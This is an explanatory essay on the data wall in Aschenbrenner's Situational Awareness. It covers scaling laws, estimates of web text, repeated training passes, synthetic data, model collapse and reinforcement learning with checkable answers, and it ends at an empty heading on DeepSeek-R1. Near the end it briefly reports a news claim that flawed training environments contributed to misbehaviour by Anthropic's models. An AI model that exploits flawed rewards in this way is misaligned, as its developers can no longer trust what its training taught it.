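# The data wall in Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

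## How the essay forecasts AI progress and where the data wall comes in

The data wall is the point at which language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can no longer improve by training on more human-written internet text, because little unused text remains. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) discussed it as a risk to his forecast that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He reached that date by extending two long-running trends, in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and he recognised that a shortage of text could stop those trends from producing better models. He guessed that the AI laboratories would find a way round the shortage.

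Aschenbrenner started at Columbia University at fifteen and graduated as valedictorian in 2021, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He later joined OpenAI, where he worked on Superalignment, the company's effort to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak. The essay series came out on 4 June (Kannegieter, 2024) and runs to about 165 pages. Aschenbrenner says at the start that he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. These sources matter for the data wall because the laboratories kept their work on it secret.

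Alongside the series, Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund of the same name that bets on AI. In November 2026 it managed more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in the AI company Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. The fund had managed twice as much before it lost money on AI shares that summer. According to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, it lost 65% in the third quarter but gained 88.5% for the year through September.

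### Pretraining, and why it needs more text

A laboratory builds a language model in stages, the first and largest of which is pretraining. The laboratory collects a vast body of text and splits it into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. At each position in the text, the model predicts the next token. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. After trillions of such steps, the laboratory has a base model. The model picks up grammar and geography without anyone programming them in, because they help with prediction. A base model is good at continuing a text but awkward to use for anything else, so the laboratory trains it further to turn it into an assistant.

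Researchers track progress through pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the base model predicts text it was not trained on. They can lower the loss by giving the model more parameters or by training it on more tokens, and the computation a training run needs is roughly proportional to the product of the two. With the same computation, a very large model trained on too little text performs worse than a smaller one trained on more. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner cites the usual rule, the Chinchilla scaling laws, under which parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. A hundredfold increase in computation would therefore be used for a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text.

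The amount of text needed to train a model grows with the square root of computation, so each tenfold increase in computation calls for about three times as many tokens. For most of the history of language models, this wasn't a problem because the internet held far more text than anyone had the computing power to train on.

### Counting the OOMs

*From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay in *Situational Awareness*, forecasts AI progress by counting orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Aschenbrenner counts the OOMs of progress between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and its GPT-4 in 2023, then estimates how many more will come by the end of 2027. He gets a similar count, so he infers a similar jump in ability. He measures the OOMs in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

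The inference depends on a stable link between effective compute and ability. Aschenbrenner holds that models "predictably, reliably get better" with each OOM. In footnotes, he adds that the trend extends over more than 15 OOMs and appears in practical tests as well as in pretraining loss. OpenAI, for example, found that performance on coding problems improved smoothly over 6 OOMs of compute. He illustrates the last jump by comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, though he admits the analogy is highly imperfect.

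| Driver | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 3.5 to 4 OOMs | +2 to +3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | +1 to +3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Total effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | +3 to +6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling (outside the total) | from base model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

The figures for physical compute are the best supported. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and that the computation used to train leading models had grown by about half an OOM a year for a decade and a half. Most of that growth came from higher spending and less of it from faster chips, so Aschenbrenner asks how much companies will be willing to spend. He thinks another 2 OOMs are very likely by the end of 2027, on a cluster costing tens of billions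 of dollars, and 3 OOMs are plausible, on one costing $100 billion or more.

Algorithmic efficiency covers improvements that let a model reach the same performance with less training computation. The best evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers published openly. Between 2012 and 2021, the computation needed for a given result fell by about half an OOM a year. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. For the newest models, Aschenbrenner has to work from hints such as prices. GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-3, but each cost about the same to use at its release. From this he infers, in a calculation he calls naive, that perhaps half of the progress between them came from algorithms. His range of 1 to 3 OOMs is a hundredfold spread because the laboratories had stopped publishing the relevant numbers.

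The low ends of the ranges add up to 3 OOMs and the high ends to 6. The trendlines alone give half an OOM a year from each driver, or 4 OOMs (a factor of 10,000) in four years. Aschenbrenner's best guess is somewhat higher, at about 5 OOMs (a factor of 100,000). His central estimate for algorithms is 2 OOMs, so physical compute has to supply the other 3, which he rates only as plausible. A table in his later chapter on computing clusters dates that level of compute to about 2028. Some of the difference from the four-year forecast arises because the table starts from the GPT-4 cluster of 2022, which allows an extra year of growth.

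Situational Awareness bases its main conclusion, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", on a second jump about as large as the first. AGI has many definitions, and Aschenbrenner's is demanding. He means a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. He puts the conclusion more strongly towards the end of the essay, writing that "we are on course for AGI by 2027".

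### Unhobbling, the driver he leaves off the scale

Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean changes that release abilities a base model has but its users cannot easily reach. Examples include asking a model to reason step by step, letting it run code or browse the web, and training it on human preferences, which made ChatGPT usable. In one OpenAI experiment, people rated a small model trained on human preferences as highly as a model without this training that was more than a hundred times its size. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-4's success rate on a set of agent tasks rose from 5% for the base model to 20% for the version OpenAI released, and then to nearly 40% with better tools and further training.

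Aschenbrenner judges the gains from unhobbling roughly comparable to those from compute and from algorithmic efficiency, but he finds them hard to convert into OOMs and leaves them out of the total. His forecast still depends heavily on them. Five OOMs of effective compute would give a far better chatbot, and unhobbling is supposed to turn it into something like a remote colleague that learns a company's business, operates a computer and works alone for weeks.

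The largest potential gain he sees here is from longer thinking time. In 2024 a model could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, which he equates with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months. He cites a 2021 study of the board game Hex, in which about 1.2 OOMs more computation during play made up for 1 OOM less in training. If language models behaved similarly, 4 OOMs more thinking could match 3 OOMs of pretraining, or very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This is a big assumption, since Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner. He also observes in a footnote that the internet contains almost no records of a person's complete reasoning over a month of work, so this way past the limits of pretraining also faces a shortage of data and would require a new kind of training.

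### The place of the data wall in the forecast

Aschenbrenner first mentions the data wall in half a sentence, as a source of "potential headwinds", before he estimates any of the drivers of progress. He gives it its own section between his estimate of 1 to 3 OOMs of algorithmic efficiency and his discussion of unhobbling. There he calls the shortage of internet text a "potentially important source of variance for all of this" and supports the claim with a few token counts for current models and for the web.

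Aschenbrenner warns that the data shortage could make better models much harder to produce "even with more (effective) compute". Effective compute already includes algorithmic gains, so the shortage threatens the link between OOMs and ability, not just the estimate of algorithmic progress. A laboratory could build the giant cluster, find the expected efficiencies, and still end up with a model hardly better than its last one. Despite the massive investments, he writes, "we'd plateau". The New Atlantis presents the shortage more narrowly, as a common objection to the idea that algorithms will keep improving, and the section's position in the essay makes that reading easy.

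This is why the range of 3 to 6 OOMs does not show the stall as a separate case. The low end of 3 assumes slower growth in computers and algorithms, with each OOM still bringing its usual improvement. In a stall, models might improve little even after 5 OOMs of growth. Aschenbrenner acknowledges a "very real chance" that progress stops, leaving language models perhaps as important as the internet but well short of AGI.

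Aschenbrenner also thinks a method that got past the data wall might make progress faster than the old trend, because models are now trained mostly on poor text and could learn far more from good material. His forecast therefore has "large error bars either way". He expects laboratories to diverge too. When they all published their methods, they trained models in much the same way, but a secret solution could put one company ahead while a rival at the frontier stayed stuck. Open-source developers would find it harder to keep up.

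Aschenbrenner doesn't give a probability for the stall in this discussion. A solution is his "base case", which presumably means more likely than not, and a "very real chance" of a stall could be 10% or 40%. The difference matters for how strong the headline claim is. A reader who put the stall at 40% could still call AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible, but would hardly say that the world was on course for it. The closing caveats do restore the condition that AI progress gets through the data wall. The first way Aschenbrenner says he might be wrong is that the breakthroughs needed to do so could "prove harder than expected". He also allows that unhobbling might disappoint, that the old trendlines might break, and that an unexpected advance might bring AGI sooner.

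It is less clear which of his categories of progress a solution would fall under. He describes the search for one as a search for better sample efficiency, meaning more learning from a given amount of data, which sounds like algorithmic efficiency. But the essay also presents reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well, as a possible way past the data wall and as a small addition that might teach a finished base model to plan and correct its mistakes. The second use is unhobbling. If RL produced much better systems from base models that had barely improved, the overall forecast could come true even though pretraining had contributed less than predicted.

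### The data wall in the later chapters

Aschenbrenner does not mention the data wall in some places where a reader might look for it. In an addendum to the first essay, he argues that progress must slow after this decade and names limits on spending, chips and algorithms, but does not mention text. The second essay, on AI systems that automate AI research, has a long list of possible bottlenecks that also leaves out data. That omission is easier to understand because the essay begins at AGI, by which point a laboratory would already have got past the wall. In the same essay, Aschenbrenner calculates that the computers of 2027 could generate an internet's worth of tokens every day, but he uses the figure to convey their scale and does not propose training on those tokens.

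*Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, treats the data wall as a certainty, whereas the first essay treats it as a source of variance. The chapter says that simply scaling up current models "will hit a wall", and that no amount of extra computing power will produce a better model. The two accounts are compatible if the uncertainty concerns only whether a new method arrives in time. But the first essay says only that the old approach "could" run into serious bottlenecks, and the later chapter drops that hedge without new evidence.

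The stronger version suits Aschenbrenner's argument there, because if the old recipe has reached its limit, the new one becomes the most valuable secret a laboratory holds, and without it China would be "stuck at the data wall". He thinks such secrets could be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* compares them to EUV lithography, the chipmaking technology China would need to produce the most advanced chips. To be that valuable, the new recipe must be hard to rediscover as well as necessary. Yet in the first essay he expects some version of "the obvious and simple thing" to work once researchers get the details right. His answer is that the details are the secret, and he writes in the security chapter that many people may know the general idea, but probably only dozens at a given laboratory need to know how to carry it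 out.

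## The claim that internet text was running out

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues for the data wall by comparing the text used to train Llama 3 with the text available online. Meta trained Llama 3, its leading model in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that underlies most open training datasets, held over 100 trillion raw tokens, but much of this was spam and duplicates. A fairly simple deduplication left 30 trillion, from which he infers that Llama 3 was already using "basically all the data". Public code on GitHub contained only a few trillion tokens. Laboratories could train on the same text repeatedly, but he writes that after 16 passes the returns diminish "extremely fast to nil".

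### How much text the web held

Meta chose the size of Llama 3's dataset to suit its computing budget. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the company fitted a scaling law to small training runs and extended it to the largest model's budget of 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). According to the law, the best use of that budget was to train a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens.

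His figure for raw Common Crawl is, if anything, low. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated it at 130 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 100 to 260 trillion, in *Will we run out of data?*, a 2022 Epoch AI study revised in June 2024. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) gives 240 trillion for the crawls before 2023 alone. That count is for the DCLM-Pool collection, which according to *DataComp-LM* (2024) contains the unfiltered text of every crawl from 2013 to 2022.

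The 30 trillion figure is harder to establish because it depends on how strictly one removes duplicates. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes two cleaned versions of Common Crawl. One has 24 trillion tokens and still contains many near-duplicates. The other, Nemotron-CC, was deduplicated more strictly and has 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion that AI models wrote by rephrasing web pages.

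Even if 30 trillion tokens is right, 15 trillion is only half of that. "Basically all the data" is true only if about half of the deduplicated text is too poor to be worth using. Aschenbrenner mentions spam but doesn't estimate how much there is. Villalobos and colleagues believe that laboratories can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance, which would leave 3 to 12 trillion of the 30 trillion tokens. By that standard, Llama 3's dataset was already larger than all the good text in Common Crawl.

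Some published filtering rates look harsher than they are. The pipeline in *Dolma* (2024), an open English-language dataset, discarded 84.2% of the Common Crawl content it processed, but the language filter alone accounted for 61.7%. Filtering may also matter less when computing power is plentiful. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compared models trained on a pool of 670 million web tokens with models trained on five filtered subsets of it. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered pool than on any of the subsets. The largest pool in the study had 10 billion tokens, so this may not hold for a frontier model. If it does, much of the text that laboratories discarded in 2024 would become useful as their computing power grew.

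Common Crawl is only part of the web, which is a larger problem for "basically all the data". Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web, the pages a search engine can find, holds 510 trillion tokens, with an interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They based this on the estimated size of Google's index and the average length of a page. If 10% to 40% of that text is usable, it comes to roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens, and Llama 3's dataset was 7% to 30% of that size. Aschenbrenner's conclusion is reasonable for Common Crawl, the archive most developers used, but too strong for the internet as a whole.

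### Why a fixed supply of text limits a model

The Chinchilla scaling law expresses a base model's pretraining loss as a sum of three terms:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the constants E, A, B, a and b to the results of many training runs. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes E as the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little text.

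If D is fixed, the third term is fixed too. A laboratory can make N as large as it likes and drive the second term towards zero, but the loss can never fall below E + B/D^b. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, estimated the constants for one web dataset as E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and a = b = 0.353. Putting in numbers close to Llama 3's shows how the loss levels off:

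| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 1.945 |
| 4 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.922 |
| 40 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.911 |
| unlimited | 15 trillion | 1.903 |
| 4 trillion | 150 trillion | 1.903 |

The constants come from far smaller models, so only the pattern matters. An infinitely large model trained on 15 trillion tokens does no better than a model ten times Llama 3's size trained on ten times as much text, which takes 100 times Llama 3's computation. So enlarging the model alone can gain at most about 2 OOMs' worth of ordinary progress. Epoch AI's summary of *Will we run out of data?* gives the same limit for a dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens.

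The formula may even underestimate how much a shortage of text raises the loss of large models. It implies that the increase is the same for models of every size. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of different sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens and found that the increase was greater for larger models.

To avoid levelling off over Aschenbrenner's 2 to 3 OOMs of physical compute, a laboratory has to increase its training text in proportion to the square root of compute. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, 2 more OOMs require 10 times as much text, or 150 trillion tokens, and 3 more require about 32 times as much, or about 470 trillion. These totals are 5 and 16 times the size of the deduplicated Common Crawl. Llama 3 used an unusually large amount of text for its size, about 41 tokens per parameter. Under the more common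 rule of 20, the totals would be about 110 and 360 trillion, still far more than Common Crawl contains.

### Training on the same text again

The easiest response is to train on the same text several times. Aschenbrenner's figure of 16 passes comes from Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters. In some experiments they fixed the amount of unique text and varied the size of the model and the number of passes. In others they fixed the amount of computation and replaced some of the fresh text with repeats. Training on the same text for up to about four passes worked almost as well as training on fresh text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens for four passes ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens once.

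They then replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an "effective" amount of data, D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass. The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose value, and its best fit was 15.4. With that fit, each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. Four passes through a dataset are worth 3.7 times as much as one, and 16 are worth 10.6 times as much. However often the laboratory repeats the text, the total never exceeds 16.4 times the value of a single pass.

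By this formula, the value of repeated text declines gradually, with no sudden drop after the sixteenth pass. The seventeenth is still worth 37% as much as a pass through fresh text, the thirty-third about 13% and the sixty-fourth about 2%. Aschenbrenner's wording is close to that of the paper, which says that "returns diminish extremely fast" beyond about 16 passes and, in its abstract, that the value of added compute eventually decays to zero. Combining the two statements makes the decline sound abrupt.

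Repetition could therefore have supplied much of the text his forecast needed. Four passes through 30 trillion tokens would be worth about 112 trillion, most of what 2 more OOMs require, and 16 passes would be worth about 317 trillion. If only 12 trillion of those tokens were good enough to use, the figures would drop to 45 and 127 trillion. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that they could replace half of a model's text with Python code without harming its performance on language tasks. By Aschenbrenner's low estimate, however, there are only a few trillion tokens of code, too few to double a dataset of 15 trillion.

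For heavy repetition, though, the 2023 formula is too optimistic. A model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this, for instance in models trained for 44 passes, but their formula cannot represent it, and they left such runs out when they fitted it. Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its text. To test this, they trained the model each formula recommended for 500 million tokens of text and a fixed amount of computation. The older formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes. Theirs recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and the resulting model predicted unseen text better.

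Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats directly by comparing each model with one of the same size trained on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. The average repeat lost half its value after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten in those trained on 300. The 2023 formula puts that point at about 25 passes. When they held the amount of unique text fixed, the best number of passes also fell as models grew, from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. All these models are tiny by frontier standards, but the results suggest that for a large model trained in the standard way, repetition stops helping well before the sixteenth pass. Aschenbrenner may therefore have overestimated how long repetition keeps helping.

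### Epoch AI's estimate of the stock

Villalobos and colleagues adjusted their estimate for both quality and repetition. They started from the indexed web, kept the usable 10% to 40%, and multiplied the result by up to five to allow for repeated passes. Epoch AI gives the total as about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The 150 trillion tokens needed for 2 more OOMs are about half the central estimate, while the 470 trillion needed for 3 OOMs are above it but within the interval.

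The study then compared this stock with the growth of training datasets, which had been increasing about 2.4-fold a year. The researchers assumed that the web grew by at most 10% a year. If both trends continued, a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. A run of that size would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, some 1,300 times as much as Llama 3, or slightly over 3 OOMs more. On the central estimate, then, there was enough text for all the physical compute that Aschenbrenner expected by the end of 2027. To use that text, however, a laboratory would have had to collect the whole indexed web, which was about four times the size of Common Crawl.

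The date moves earlier if developers "overtrain", meaning they train a smaller model on more text so that it costs less to run. Epoch AI calculated that using five times the usual number of tokens per parameter would exhaust the stock by 2027, and using a hundred times by 2025. Text was also getting harder to access. A December 2024 feature in Nature describes an audit that found that the share of tokens closed to crawlers in the best and most used web sources rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024.

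Villalobos and colleagues expect that private text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, even if one laboratory could use all of it. They estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but using them would raise serious privacy and legal problems, and no single company controls them all. Villalobos told Nature that a tenfold increase in the stock "only buys you around three years of scaling", so even a large error in the estimated stock would move the date of the shortage by only a few years.

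The errors have been large. In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, because it estimated the supply at only about 10 trillion tokens. The group raised its estimate after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could match books and papers as training data, and that models could be trained on the same text several times. Villalobos and colleagues published the new estimate on 6 June 2024, two days after Aschenbrenner's series came out. It was still the standard reference in autumn 2026, when Chai and Xiong cited it as evidence that text was growing more slowly than compute.

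### Getting more from the same text

Since 2025, researchers have been asking how to train a model when text is scarce but computing power isn't. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens but set no limit on computation. With the usual settings, making more passes over the text or adding parameters eventually made the models worse. The researchers prevented this by using up to 30 times the normal weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so makes memorising harder. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling.

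The researchers estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best result these techniques could reach with unlimited computation. An ensemble of five models that they trained did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. Ensembles take a lot of computation to run, but a single small model trained on the output of an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the benefit. In a separate test on mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens slightly outperformed a standard model trained on 73 billion.

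Other groups have confirmed that the training method makes a large difference. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that an earlier recipe, trained on 100 million tokens, reached its best loss at 10^19 FLOP and got worse with more compute. When they adjusted the settings to each model's size and added ensembling, the loss kept falling as they added compute.

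Some of the reported gains turned out to be smaller than they first looked. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words, outperformed ordinary models, which predict the next token. Xu and colleagues reproduced the advantage with normal weight decay, but the two kinds of model performed about equally well once the weight decay was raised for both. Hiding some of the input still helped an ordinary model a little, by as much as having 1.3 times the text.

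By the square-root rule, a fivefold saving in text would cover about 1.4 more OOMs of compute, roughly half of the growth in physical compute that Aschenbrenner forecast. But Kim and colleagues tested their methods on at most 1.6 billion tokens, nearly 10,000 times fewer than Llama 3 used. Their curves suggest that the saving stays constant as datasets grow, though they describe this analysis as preliminary. The methods also use much more computation per token, so a laboratory would have to use part of its larger cluster to make up for the shortage of text.

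Aschenbrenner was right that compute was outgrowing the supply of text, so standard pretraining would gain less and less from bigger computers. He was also right that the problem could arise within the period of his forecast, since Epoch AI's range begins in 2026. But his evidence did not show that it would arise "very soon", as he wrote in 2024. Llama 3's training had used nearly all the good text in one archive, but a laboratory that searched more widely, repeated its text a few times and changed its training settings had perhaps 2 or 3 OOMs of growth left.

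## The bet on synthetic data, self-play and reinforcement learning

Aschenbrenner did not know how the laboratories would get past the data wall. In *Situational Awareness* he named three approaches that researchers were reportedly trying: synthetic data, which is training material that AI models write; self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself; and reinforcement learning (RL). He had five reasons for thinking that something of this kind would work.

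### Confidence inside the laboratories

Aschenbrenner reported that people in the industry seemed "very bullish". He quoted one of them, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had said on a podcast that a naive look suggested data would soon run out, but "my guess is that this will not be a blocker", because there were many ways round the problem. Aschenbrenner could not point to a result, because the laboratories no longer published such research.

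In *The Data Wall is Important*, Justis Mills (2024) replied that companies would talk this way whether or not they had a solution. They needed investors and customers, and if OpenAI sounded sure of itself while Anthropic did not, the money would go to OpenAI. Each company might also take the others' confidence as evidence and grow more confident. Mills had not heard even a rumour that any laboratory had solved the problem.

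The objection is sound, since a statement is weak evidence for a claim if people would make it whether or not the claim were true. A reader in June 2024 had no way to tell whether these statements were more than salesmanship. In hindsight, they probably had some basis. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, three months after the essays came out. According to the AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, an outside reconstruction, the company had started training models to reason around 2023 or 2024, partly by RL on problems whose answers a computer could check.

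### Learning from a textbook

The second argument compares a language model with a student. A model in pretraining skims a dense mathematics textbook once, using about the same effort on every word. A student reads a couple of pages, thinks about them, discusses them with friends, and keeps trying the exercises after failing until the material makes sense. Aschenbrenner thought synthetic data, self-play and RL were all attempts to let models study more like the student, so that they would learn more from the same text.

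In a footnote, Aschenbrenner describes a "missing middle" between the two ways a model can learn. Pretraining changes the model's parameters permanently but needs an enormous amount of text. A model can also learn from very little text in its prompt. When Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a dictionary and grammar materials for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online, the model learned to translate into it from English about as well as a person using the same materials. But this kind of learning doesn't change the model's parameters, so it is gone in the next conversation. People turn short-term learning into lasting skill by practising, and he hoped the new methods would do the same for models.

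Human learning shows that much better sample efficiency is possible, but not that anyone is close to achieving it. Mills accepted the brain only as proof that it could be done "theoretically". The comparison may also overstate how efficiently a student learns from a textbook, because the student starts with a brain shaped by evolution and years of experience of the physical world.

The Kalamang result is better evidence than the analogy because the learner was a language model. It suggests that the difficulty is storing what the model has worked out. But Aschenbrenner had no method for storing it, and he lacked the estimate a forecast for 2027 needs of how long finding one would take.

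### Better data and the risk of collapse

Aschenbrenner also thought that laboratories were wasting most of their computing power on bad text. He wrote that the internet is "mostly crap", such as shopping pages and text written to attract search engines. He thought a model trained with as much computation as GPT-4, but only on excellent material such as the full reasoning of people working through hard scientific problems, might be far more capable, so solving the data shortage could speed up progress.

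The models of mid-2024 offer some support for this. In the newsletter essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimates that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.6 were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 but performed as well or better. The essay credits better data towards the end of training, synthetic examples of how to follow instructions, and training on human and AI feedback. Nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributed. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that unfiltered text helps small models. If it also helps large ones, poor text is more useful than Aschenbrenner assumed.

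The harder problem is getting trillions of tokens of excellent text. People have not written that much, so models would have to, and a model trained on its own output can get worse. Mills gives the example of a model that wrongly predicts that people say "fiddle dee dee" all the time. It puts the phrase into its synthetic text, the next model learns the habit from that text, and the error grows.

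In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues showed a related effect in practice. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

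When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare items disappear first. Suppose an expression makes up one in a million of the items in a dataset. A model that has learned this frequency perfectly and then generates a million items will omit the expression entirely about 37% of the time. When that happens, the next model can't recover the expression because it is missing from the training data. Over many generations, the text loses its unusual parts, and each model adds errors of its own.

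This experiment is a poor guide to what a laboratory would do, because each generation of synthetic text replaced the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data, the models degraded only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues added each generation's output to all the earlier data. In a simple statistical model that they solved exactly, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations when new data replaced the old, but stayed below about 1.6 times its starting value when the data accumulated, however many generations followed. Language models trained on short stories showed the same contrast.

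Keeping the human text stops a model from getting worse, but Aschenbrenner's bet required models to get better. That requires a way to tell good synthetic text from bad. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) tested this with matrix calculations and news summaries, and found that selecting the better outputs prevented the decline, even with an imperfect checker. The selection adds information the model lacked about which of its answers were right. Synthetic data can therefore help where a laboratory has a good way to check it.

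### AlphaGo and the need for a score

Aschenbrenner's model for this approach was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. It first learned to imitate games by human experts, then played millions of games against itself and became better than any person. In its match against Lee Sedol, it played the famous move 37, which Aschenbrenner said no human would have made. Pretraining corresponds to the imitation stage. He called finding an equivalent of the second stage a key research problem, both for getting past the data wall and for exceeding human intelligence.

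Mills pointed out in a footnote that a program for chess or any other game has a signal of victory. It can play a game to the end, check who won, and favor the moves that led to the win. A language model predicts text, so it "wins" by guessing what a person wrote next. If the model writes the text itself, there is no human text to check its guesses against, so it has no such signal.

Verifiable rewards answer this objection for mathematics and code. The laboratory scores the model on whether it reaches the right answer, which a computer can check, instead of on whether its text resembles human text. One such problem is to count the positive whole numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by 7 but not by 5. The answer is 114, because 28 of the 142 multiples of 7 are also multiples of 5. With the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses, training on this problem would go as follows.

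1. The model writes, say, 16 separate solutions. It picks each token partly at random, so the solutions differ.
2. A program reads the final answer of each solution and compares it with 114. Suppose four are right and get a score of 1. The other twelve get 0, perhaps because they forgot to remove the multiples of 5 and answered 142.
3. The program subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.43. Each correct solution now has a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.
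4. The training program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the correct solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable.
5. The model moves on to other problems and repeats the process many thousands of times.

Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy. If solutions that check for double counting are right more often, the model will learn to check more often, even if nobody told it to. For code, the program runs tests on what the model wrote instead of comparing a number. The method gets around the shortage of text because the model can produce any number of solutions to a single problem with a known answer and learn from them.

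This method has limits that self-play in Go does not. If all 16 solutions are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing, so it must already be able to solve a problem some of the time. A correct answer reached by bad reasoning gets full marks. A long solution gets only one score, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every token, so the method needs a lot of computation for each thing learned. In Go, the opponent gets stronger as the program does, but here a laboratory has to keep finding or building harder problems. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has thousands of such training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents of misbehaviour by its models.

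### The record of earlier walls

Aschenbrenner wrote that deep learning had managed to "crash through every supposed wall over the last decade", so his base case was that it would do so again. One of his examples is MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions. When researchers released it in 2021, the best models solved about 5%, and the researchers thought that just building larger models would be an impractical way to solve the rest. The best score was 50% by the middle of 2022 and over 90% by 2024. In another example, the economist Bryan Caplan bet in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams by 2029, but GPT-4 got one within about two months.

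Such a record supports a prediction only to the extent that the cases are similar. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this kind of inference, eight successes in eight attempts give the ninth a 9 in 10 probability of success, but the rule assumes that all nine cases are of the same kind. The earlier walls were mostly tasks that sceptics thought models could not do, and laboratories overcame many of them with larger models and more text. The data wall is different because it is a shortage of that text. The list also comes from someone looking for walls that had been overcome, and a fair count would include the research projects that failed.

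The MATH example does fit in one respect. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" said that progress would probably need new algorithms, and to some extent it did. The first model to reach about 50% generated 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. This gives some reason to expect that well-funded researchers will find a new method when the old one is not enough, but it is weak evidence about whether they will find it by 2027.

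### What DeepSeek-R1 showed

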